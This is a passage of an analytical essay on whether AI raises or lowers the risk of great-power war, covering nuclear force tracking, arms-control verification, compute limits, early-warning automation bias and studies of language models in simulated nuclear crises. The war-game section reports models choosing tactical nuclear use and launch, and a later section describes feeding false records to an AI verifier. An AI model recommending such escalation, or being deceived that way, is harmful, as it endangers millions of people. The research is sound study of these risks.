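To disarm a rival, however, an attacker must destroy almost every weapon at once. Suppose the rival has 50 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, and an average of 2.5 launchers would survive. Even with a 99% chance against each launcher, the chance of destroying all 50 would be only about 61%. The results might not be independent, though. An attacker that had broken the code used by all 50 crews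 could have a much better chance of destroying every launcher. But a single error in the attacker's tracking software could let dozens escape.

Horowitz also points out that an attacker that finds a launcher may still fail to hit it. The attacker has to track all the launchers at once, send their positions to its own forces and fire before they move. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away in half an hour. Redirecting a missile in flight might solve this problem, but the missile would then depend on outside signals. According to Press, American nuclear weapons generally do not rely on such signals for guidance, partly because an enemy could interfere with the signals. Conventional weapons can receive updates more easily, but the attacker would still have to get enough of them close to the targets without alerting the other side.

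Submarines are even harder to follow. An underwater drone has limited space and power, must stay quiet, and cannot easily send data through seawater. Horowitz argues that tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow passages, would require so many sensors that AI would not be enough without better batteries and smaller electronics.

Critics have questioned Lieber and Press's evidence on this point. In the exchange published as *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for claiming that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. A review for ISSF, a forum on international security, noted that Lieber and Press relied on Cold War data about Soviet submarines and might have made mobile launchers sound easier to find than they are. They do have a striking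 precedent for submarine vulnerability, since the United States at times followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, but it doesn't establish how vulnerable submarines are today.

The strongest reason Fearon's chapter gives for an attacker to hesitate is that nobody could fully test an attack on another country's entire nuclear force. Unlike an air traffic system, which can improve through daily use, the attack would have to work the first time, with thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people performing as expected. AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success, because it would have no comparable attacks to learn from.

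The defender can also respond by building decoys, moving launchers at random and keeping command systems off the internet. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries hide missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines could not follow. He also mentions more alarming options, including hiding nuclear weapons near an enemy's ports. Countermeasures could therefore preserve deterrence while making accidents or theft more likely. They also take time. China relied for years on a small, vulnerable force, and Press reports that it has only recently begun to build one designed to survive an attack and retaliate.

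These replies make a planned disarming strike between the largest nuclear powers unlikely, and Lieber and Press agree that powerful countries should still be able to protect their weapons. The replies are less reassuring about a crisis, because a government that merely fears its missiles might be vulnerable may put them on higher alert or send its launchers out of their bases. Its rival could then mistake these precautions for preparations to attack. Fearon considers such mutual fear more likely than a deliberate strike to cause a war, and Press notes that even sceptics about AI's ability to find hidden weapons expect the people who operate them to feel less secure.

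### When does seeing more make war less likely?

A discovery does most for peace when both sides know about it. If only one side knows, even accurate intelligence can make war more likely. Suppose A and B agree that A would win with probability 0.6. A's AI then finds a flaw in B's air defences, which raises A's estimate to 0.85. A now demands at least 0.75 of the prize, but B, unaware of the flaw, will still concede only 0.7. A could justify its demand by revealing the flaw, but B would then fix it. A therefore has a reason to stay silent and attack.

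If A had instead found a weakness that B could not quickly fix, such as a shortage of missiles, it could have shown B the evidence. Both would then put A's chance of winning at 0.85, and B would concede up to 0.95. Early and Gartzke similarly argue that advantages that are obvious and hard to undo usually lead to concessions instead of war. Much of what AI could add to intelligence, especially access to a rival's computer networks, is more like the secret flaw, which B could fix once A revealed it, than like the satellite photograph.

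The effect of intelligence also depends on what it reveals. Knowing that a rival has 50 launchers can prevent an exaggerated fear of its strength, while knowing where all 50 are at this moment could help destroy them. A satellite photograph released after three days still shows how many launchers there are, but not where they are now. Deception can also help preserve peace, depending on what it hides. Decoys that protect missiles from attack make a first strike less attractive, whereas decoys that make an invasion force look weak can lead a rival to refuse a deal that it should accept.

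Whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war therefore depends on the relative size of these effects. Suppose, using invented figures, that without AI, misjudgement of a rival's strength causes a 0.6% annual risk of great-power war, and fear of losing nuclear forces causes another 0.1%. If AI cuts the first risk by a third and doubles the second, the total falls from 0.7% to 0.6%. If it cuts the first by the same amount but raises the second to 0.4%, the total rises to 0.8%. Greater fear of a first strike could thus outweigh the benefit of better ordinary intelligence.

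Evidence from satellites suggests that better intelligence somewhat reduces the risk of great powers going to war through misjudgement. AI's contribution to that reduction is probably modest because the satellites are already in place. Better tracking could also make governments fear a first strike, and whether that fear cancels the benefit depends mainly on how quickly they can protect their submarines and launchers as tracking improves.

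## Can AI make agreements between rivals easier to verify and keep?

Two rivals may both prefer a limit on weapons to an arms race but fail to agree on one because each fears the other will cheat. Verification, which means checking that parties to an agreement are keeping their promises, can ease both that fear and the commitment problem.

The nuclear powers currently have little to verify, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Russia had offered to keep the main limits, the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and by August there was no dialogue.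 In late September the Kremlin complained that negotiations should already have begun, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. A new treaty is still far off, although the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's (2026) article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*.

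### How software could help inspectors

Russia opposes intrusive inspections on its territory, so Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose relying on satellites instead. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data on their weapons, and make those weapons easier to observe by satellite. The inspecting state could pick a missile silo, for example, and ask the other state to open the silo door while a satellite passed over. Each state would also open the hatches of its submarines in port, and could put markings visible from space on its mobile launchers and bombers.

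Satellites can already do much of this verification. Digging a 24-metre-deep silo for an American Minuteman missile produces some 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Korda (2026) reports in *Eyes in the Sky* that independent researchers discovered 320 new silos in China in 2021. It is harder to see whether a silo holds a missile. The best commercial images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, and in one of them Morić and Korda could not tell whether a submarine's open tubes contained missiles or just protective seals. American military satellites can achieve 10 centimetres or better. Even a perfect image of an uncovered missile would show only how many warheads it appears to carry, since some could be decoys.

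AI would help by sorting through the satellites' images. Software first lines up images of the same place from different days and marks what has changed. Radar images are especially useful because radar works at night and through cloud. Another program then identifies the objects in each image. Morić and Korda show a program that counts and classifies aircraft at a Russian air base. The software compares its count with the number the country has declared, and a human analyst examines any mismatch. If the analyst can't explain it, the analyst's government can ask the other side for an explanation or choose that site for its next inspection.

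Combining different sensors reduces false alarms. Suppose a program checks 20,000 images a year, of which 20 show an undeclared launcher. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, analysts receive 18 real cases and about 200 false alarms. A second type of sensor that confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones would leave about 16 real cases and 10 false alarms. This works only if the sensors make different mistakes, and a good decoy might fool both.

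Flagging also makes inspections more likely to catch cheating. Suppose a country declares 100 silos empty but has hidden missiles in five of them, and the inspecting state may inspect ten. If it chooses at random, it has a 42% chance of finding at least one missile. If software that tracks service vehicles narrows the search to 20 silos, including four of the five with missiles, the chance rises to 96%.

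Some of these benefits would exist without machine learning. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the SALT II treaty until 1986 without ratifying it, and monitored each other's compliance with satellites and other intelligence. AI makes such monitoring faster and cheaper, and may catch smaller violations. Morić and Korda want to base an agreement on existing satellites and recognition software, but no such agreement exists.

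### What monitoring gives away

A state could dispel fears that it will cheat on an arms control agreement by letting inspectors go everywhere, so those fears do not fully explain why such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states refuse because inspectors would also see things that could help an attacker. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the side doing the monitoring would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

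In their model, state B promises not to arm and state A monitors it. B can try to arm secretly at a cost k, and in any one period the attempt succeeds with probability λ. Monitoring detects an attempt with probability τ. An agreement can deter B from cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and also the most A can offer B as a reward. G is how much better off B would be with the new arms than under the punishment for cheating. As in Powell's condition, δ is the value of the next period relative to this one. The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, either because A detects the attempt or because the finished weapons become obvious. The right side is what B expects to gain.

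Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, S is 0.5, G is 4 and k is 0.05. Values are measured in units of what the disputed prize is worth in one period. Monitoring then has to catch at least 65% of attempts. If the weapon takes longer to build, so that λ is only 0.05, 25% is enough. If any monitoring that catches more than half of attempts would also reveal so much that A would prefer to attack, the two states could limit the slow weapon but not the fast one.

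Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the great powers limited them without inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspections, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production. Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to help it against Germany.

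Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had no weapons of mass destruction in 2003, but it had obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to want access. But the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly placed spies in earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off. They may be overstating this, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason to fight.

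### When AI eases the trade-off and when it worsens it

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, shows how technology can help. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. Negotiators settled on more limited inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Relations between the superpowers were also improving, so the sensor alone does not explain the treaty's success.

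AI could do the same for more complicated questions. Software inside a sealed device could examine a detailed image, report only whether it contained a banned weapon, and delete the image. In the example, this might let monitoring catch 80% of attempts before it revealed too much, which would make a limit on the fast weapon possible too. AI could also remove the need for access if it helped A learn more from its own satellites. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the first SALT agreement possible after a similar proposal had failed in 1964.

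But software that finds violations can also find other secrets in the same data. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a state has to worry about what a rival could infer from stored data using future AI, as well as what it can infer today. The state may therefore share less, which leaves the rival less sure that the state is complying and more likely to demand further access. Better AI could thus make an agreement harder to reach.

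Morić and Korda's proposal carries a similar risk, because markings that help satellites count mobile launchers might also help an attacker's software track them. Counting launchers only in their bases, at agreed times, would reduce this risk.

Better detection also does not settle how much detection is enough. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat, and AI will help them think of more.

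### Why AI itself is hard to limit

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI can look almost identical. An inspector who finds software that coordinates delivery drones cannot easily tell whether it could also direct armed ones. AI is also so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that an inspection close enough to find out would reveal many other secrets. Countries accept nuclear inspections more readily because nuclear power plants are fairly isolated, so a visit to one reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

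Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest that governments keep military uses of AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on special chips or isolated networks, and explain their decisions in ways auditors can follow. Other countries would have to accept the same rules to receive advanced military AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of markets. The American chemical industry had a similar reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, since exclusion could have cost it up to $600 million a year.

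Similar technologies have become easier to tell apart before. Long-range missiles and space rockets once had similar launch sites, but the two became easy to distinguish when governments moved the missiles into underground silos to protect them and kept the space rockets above ground.

A watermark is less convincing than a silo, however, because a system without one could still be military. A state could secretly adapt an unmarked civilian model, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to cut the time for such conversions from months to hours. They acknowledge that the cartel could work only if secret leads were short and gave no decisive advantage, and if the rules did not expose company secrets. Short, indecisive leads also make AI less likely to cause a preventive war, so the cartel is least feasible when the risk of such a war is highest.

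### Checking limits on computing power

Computing power may be the easiest part of AI to monitor. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which need large buildings, electricity and cooling. Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. This would give both countries some warning, though it would not stop either from developing AI.

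Proposals for checking such limits differ in what they would reveal. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses the most ambitious of them, chips with built-in controls that prevent models from gaining certain capabilities.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and data centres | Where large amounts of computing power are | Could miss secret sites, and does not show what the chips are doing |
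| Usage records from data centres | Whether a training run stayed below the limit | Could expose other work on the same chips |
| Cryptographic reports from the chips | Whether a run stayed below the limit, without details of the training | Many reports together could reveal a laboratory's schedule |
| Chips with built-in controls | That models trained on them lack certain capabilities | May need several more years of development |

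No international agreement yet uses any of these methods. They would also have to work together, because a cryptographic report is useful only if inspectors know that the chip exists. Daley says recent work has measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers the approach unproven against a hostile state.

A limit on training runs would also become outdated. If training became twice as efficient each year, a run at the limit after three years would achieve as much as a run eight times larger did at the start. Developers could also get around the limit by splitting a large run among several companies, or by letting a model reason for longer after training. And a country that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to warn its rival, as Daley accepts.

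### Promising not to exploit a lead

A leading state could instead keep its advantage and promise not to use it to dominate others. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might make such a promise believable. Leaders can easily make the promise without meaning it, and even sincere leaders may change their minds or leave office.

A public promise puts a country's reputation at risk. In the paper's simplest model, this restrains an aggressive government only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain by dominating its rival. That condition is hard to meet, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would have less need of a good reputation. Spending money to demonstrate good intentions does not help much either, because an aggressive government would gladly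 pay to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to dominate.

Several other measures would make a promise harder to break. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint. According to the paper, any one of these would probably be inadequate, but several together might be enough.

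The paper's more speculative mechanisms would depend less on goodwill. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, though rivals would have to be sure that it had no other weapons. Or an automatic system could cut the power to its military data centres if it struck first, though an enemy might try to trigger the system with false evidence. None of these mechanisms exists for AI, and according to the paper, the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

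A rival needs less reassurance from American promises if it already doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it for domination. Suppose the rival thinks domination would be five times as bad as a war now. In the paper's model, it would then attack if it put the chance of domination above 20%. If it gives those three possibilities probabilities of 50%, 60% and 80%, the chance of domination is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%, so it attacks. If American promises lower the last probability to 60%, the chance of domination falls to 18% and it does not attack. But if the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the promises would have to lower the last probability from 80% to below 20% to prevent an attack.

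### An AI judge that both sides trust

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the trade-off between transparency and security by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. But it is hard to find one that both states trust to stay neutral and keep spies out. An AI system might be able to play this role. The two governments would build or approve it together, give it access to secret records, and receive only its verdict. They would then erase its memory, which they cannot do with human inspectors.

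The governments would still have to trust the machine. Each would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in it, or had replaced the approved version with an altered one. A country under inspection could also feed it false records. If both had copies to examine, each could privately practise deceiving it. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises a related problem with weapons that fire only after an attack, because each side would push for criteria that it secretly knew how to fool.

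Even simple verdicts can reveal secrets if there are enough of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish among about a million possibilities, so a government that chose its questions carefully could learn much more than whether its rival had complied. The agreement would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often either side could ask them.

An AI judge is therefore most promising for narrow questions that both sides can test, such as whether a container holds a banned missile. It would be much less reliable at deciding who started a cyberattack or whether a government intends to keep a promise. It also could not enforce its verdict, so a great power that lost could ignore the ruling, and other states would have to decide how to respond.

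### How much does a possible treaty count?

Most of the benefits in this section depend on agreements that do not exist. An estimate of AI's net effect should weight these benefits by the chance that rivals make the agreements, and count them only for the years the agreements would be in force. Such agreements could take a long time to reach. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for verifying a nuclear test ban before a treaty included them.

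Rivals might also reach an agreement without AI, so the expected benefit of that agreement has to be subtracted. Suppose an arms control treaty has a 10% chance without AI and would lower the risk of great-power war by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that better verification with AI raises the chance to 15% and the reduction to 2.4 points. The expected reduction is 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 points without AI and 0.15 × 2.4 = 0.36 points with it. AI's contribution through the treaty is the difference of 0.16 points, rather than the full 2.4-point reduction the treaty would bring.

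AI's effect on arms control could either lower or raise the risk of war. If secret military AI made governments so suspicious that the chance of a treaty fell to 5%, the expected reduction in risk with AI would be only 0.12 points. The risk of war would then be 0.08 points higher than without AI, even though AI had improved verification.

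## Does AI in early warning and crisis advice raise or lower the risk?

Without AI, people would still misread warning screens and give presidents bad advice. AI played no part when a pilot got lost and strayed into Soviet airspace in 1962. AI's marginal effect in a crisis is the difference between the mistakes people make with AI and those they would make with older software and human advisers.

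### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had to judge within minutes whether the report was true. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Petrov later explained that he had not expected the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

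Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. The danger was real, but other people would have had to make the same mistake for war to start. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors could have checked whether radar on the ground also showed missiles.

Oko did not use machine learning, so its false alarm is evidence about the risk without AI. It shows that older warning systems also fail, and that safety can depend on one sceptical officer. It does not show whether AI would have done better. Software trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the cause, probably sunlight reflected from clouds, but it might also have reported an attack with high confidence if its training images had included nothing similar. One good decision also does not show how reliable human judgement is, since another officer on duty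 that night might have reported an attack.

### Minutes gained and minutes lost

According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. Faster detection could give them more time. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, and detecting and assessing it takes eight, the leader has 17 minutes to decide. If AI halves those eight minutes, the leader has 21.

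AI may also help to build weapons that shorten this time. Hypersonic gliders manoeuvre around sensors, and AI Frontiers describes them as relying on AI-enabled guidance. If a glider stays hidden until nine minutes before impact, the leader in the example has five minutes with AI-assisted warning and only one without it. Whether AI has helped depends on whether gliders would exist without it. AI adds four minutes if they would, but takes away 12 if it made them possible. Work on such weapons began before the current AI boom, so a world without machine learning would probably have some of them.

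Extra minutes matter because leaders under stress tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them. Four minutes would not allow that kind of debate but might be enough time to check a second sensor.

Outside early-warning systems, AI could also increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons by speeding up conventional war. Horowitz writes that a government that expects to lose an AI-driven conventional war very quickly might plan to launch its nuclear missiles on warning, before an attack lands, or let local commanders decide whether to launch. But he adds that nuclear war plans already assume that a conventional war is going badly and that time is short, so faster fighting might not change them much.

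### When a better machine makes a worse team

Warning software trained on simulated attacks could fail in a situation that the simulations left out. An enemy might also tamper with the training data or feed the system false signals. A great power would have little reason to fake signs of its own attack, since it would risk retaliation, but a third party might want to start a war between two others.

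An officer could catch such errors, as Petrov did, but only by doubting the machine. Automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine, leads people to hand over judgements they are better placed to make. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people performed a monitoring task. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its bad advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Misplaced confidence also contributed to friendly-fire deaths in 2003, when Patriot air-defence systems misidentified friendly aircraft.

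Whether AI helps can depend on the size of this effect. Suppose older software causes one serious false alarm every ten years, and officers recognise 95% of such alarms as false. They would then mistake one for a real attack about every 200 years. Now suppose machine learning halves the number of false alarms, but officers who have come to rely on it recognise only 85% of them. They would then make that mistake about every 133 years, even though the software produces fewer false alarms. The officers would have to recognise at least 90% for the new system to be no worse than the old one.

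Armed forces know about these problems. Horowitz points out that they test their systems strictly and want to keep control of their most destructive weapons. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise rules out a fully automatic response, but the human could still accept the system's output without questioning it.

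### Trust that runs ahead, then lags behind

Horowitz expects trust in military AI to pass through three stages. At first, people believe a new system is better than it is, and automation bias is at its worst. Accidents and disappointments then reduce their trust while the technology keeps improving, so they trust it too little. With enough experience, their expectations match its performance.

His example of the second stage is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to the better breech-loading and repeating rifles available. More recently, soldiers in a survey preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities.

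In the first stage of the warning example, officers recognise only 85% of false alarms, and AI raises the risk. In the second stage, they would ignore the new software and go back to the old system, so a false alarm would get past them every 200 years, the same as without AI. In the third stage, there would be half as many false alarms and officers would recognise 95% of them, so AI would lower the risk to one missed false alarm every 400 years.

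Horowitz treats distrust as a danger too, because people who ignore a good system will fail to spot false alarms that it could have exposed. But ignoring the system is no worse than having no AI, provided that the armed forces have kept their older equipment and enough watch officers. Horowitz acknowledges that a little too much distrust could even be useful in missile warning, because it protects against automation bias.

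The cycle is plausible but need not always occur. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without excessive enthusiasm, and an early accident could make armed forces abandon a useful system. Missile warning may take unusually long to reach the third stage. Soldiers learn about a rifle by firing it every week, but an officer might never see a serious false alarm outside an exercise. If engineers replace the software every year, the officer's experience may not apply to the current version. The years of excessive trust could therefore last longer than the example suggests, although training on realistic failures could shorten them.

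### Which governments would take the risk?

Horowitz argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to take risks with AI, because they can wait for better information. A government that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of an attack may want a faster response, even from an unreliable system. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States, which decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber.

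Russia fits the argument less well. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet President Putin announced an uncrewed underwater nuclear weapon, Poseidon, in 2018. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which make it rely more on nuclear weapons. He adds that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers. Such a leader might see an officer like Petrov as a weakness.

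Automation of this kind does not require modern AI. According to most accounts, Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system, could pass on launch authority if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Such a system could cause a catastrophe through a false alarm, but it could also calm a leader who would otherwise feel pressed to fire before an attack landed.

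If Horowitz is right, AI that makes submarines and mobile missiles easier to track also gives their owners a reason to automate, so the risks reinforce each other. This is still a prediction, which he calls an empirical question for the years ahead.

### Would a human or a machine start the war?

AI Frontiers gives several reasons to expect leaders to keep the nuclear launch decision for themselves. Opponents could manipulate an AI's inputs, voters would punish a leader who proposed giving AI the decision, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none about nuclear decisions. Armed forces mostly use AI for support work away from the battlefield, such as medicine and logistics. In combat, they want it for fast-moving tasks such as finding and hitting mobile targets, whereas their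 nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance.

These are good reasons to think that no machine will have the authority to start a nuclear war, but they are less convincing about AI advice. AI Frontiers argues that leaders would not blindly follow an AI against their own judgement, but a model could influence that judgement before they have formed it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Language models could still help write the assessments and choose the options those humans see. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), the strategy professor Kenneth Payne says that nobody is giving chatbots control of missiles, but that armed forces already use them to advise human strategists.

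### What language models do in war games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

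At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Rates for individual models ranged from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats and displays, which are milder. Full-scale nuclear war was rare, happening three times by Payne's count, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

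GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when a scenario had a deadline. In open-ended games, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four games it played against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

The rules probably explain part of this. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Players who wanted to win therefore had a strong reason to escalate and got little for making concessions. Real leaders, by contrast, can sometimes end a crisis with a trade that both sides accept.

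In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made the incentive to launch even stronger. A model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a country that could not retaliate, so launching always won. Touchent tested nine models in three scenarios and four languages, running each combination 30 times, and launch rates ranged from 0% to 100%. When the country it advised was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, telling the model to write out its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37%.

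Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions instead of having them play a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and varying the countries and wording turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model, but chose to use them in less than 2%.

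All three experiments included GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition in Touchent's experiment, and chose nuclear use in under 2% of responses in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. These figures measure different things in different settings, but a model whose behavior can look reckless or restrained depending on the test has no single escalation rate that a forecaster could use to estimate the risk of war.

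Asking a model the same question again can also change its answer. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Answers also varied by country, with models choosing nuclear options most often when advising North Korea (31%) and least often when advising the United States (10%). But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier set of foreign-policy scenarios in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

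Decisions to start a conventional war may matter more for great powers, since a nuclear war would probably begin as a conventional one. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o mini, an older model, 64,000 times to rate its willingness to order a military intervention from 0 to 100. The five scenarios included an attack on a self-governing island and the defence of such an island against a neighbouring great power. The average answer was 35. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, while heavy casualties or economic damage lowered it by much less. An adviser with these tendencies would be dangerous if given an overconfident forecast of victory. But average scores ranged from 2 to 39 across the models tested, so a government's choice of model could matter more than its decision to use one.

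### The missing human players

AI Frontiers accepts as accurate a newspaper headline, based on Payne's study, that AI models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. The study had no human players, so it can't support that comparison. Payne does call the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But real leaders have not faced these scenarios under the game's rules. People may also be bolder in a game than they would be in office, so a fair comparison would use people playing the same game.

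Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 15% of a set of scenarios. Replacing experienced officials with the model would make threats more common if the officials would recommend one in 5% of the scenarios, but rarer if they would do so in 25%. Without a human baseline, an escalation rate therefore can't show whether AI makes escalation more or less likely, let alone by how much. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human baseline, and add that a useful one would need a wide range of people because experts can disagree sharply.

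An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. This is the most relevant evidence that AI advice might raise the risk, but the game had no nuclear options and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

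Even a perfect comparison of models with experts would not show how leaders respond to the advice. A leader might reject an aggressive recommendation, or accept it more readily because it came from a computer. A better experiment would randomly assign teams of officials to play the same crisis with or without an AI adviser, then compare their decisions. If teams with AI escalated in 12% of games and teams without it in 15%, AI would have made escalation less likely in that setting, even if the model was aggressive when it played alone.

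Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games played only by models provide data about models, not about the human behaviour that leads to war. This is a strong reason not to treat Payne's results as a forecast of how leaders would act. The objection has less force when judging AI advisers, because the model's behaviour is then part of what we want to know.

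They also suggest why models escalate. Nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on published texts would learn from the threats but not the doubts. If this explanation is right, better training material could make models more cautious. A government could also add its own instructions and secret documents, so its adviser may behave quite differently from the public model tested in an experiment.

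### Testing plans before a crisis

AI advice may be safer and more useful when there is time to question it. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, Leo Keay uses language models to explore possible wars, including a US-China war over Taiwan in 2030. He gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the simulation hundreds of times under different conditions.

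In these simulations, states tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional war, well before their own survival was at stake. The strikes were usually limited, and decisive victories were rare. A government that planned to win quickly and expected its rival to accept defeat could learn that it might be in the most danger when it is winning. It could then look for a way to let the rival stop fighting without humiliation.

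Keay reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. This is encouraging, but the support is only partly independent because he built insights from human exercises into the simulations. Running the simulations a thousand times with one model would show how that model's answers vary, but every run could still share the same mistaken assumption about how a Chinese or American leader would react.

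Panda and Reddie would keep people as the players and use AI to write the scenarios, suggest how an opponent might respond and search the records afterwards for patterns. Armed forces already run such exercises without AI, so AI would help by making them cheaper and more varied, and so exposing more flaws in their plans. This could prevent a war if planners discovered that a blockade or limited strike they thought was safe was likely to provoke a larger response. The same tools could make a war more likely if leaders took Keay's finding that nuclear strikes usually stayed limited as evidence that they could fight a nuclear war and keep it small.

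## Do published estimates let AI lower the risk, and how should one be built?

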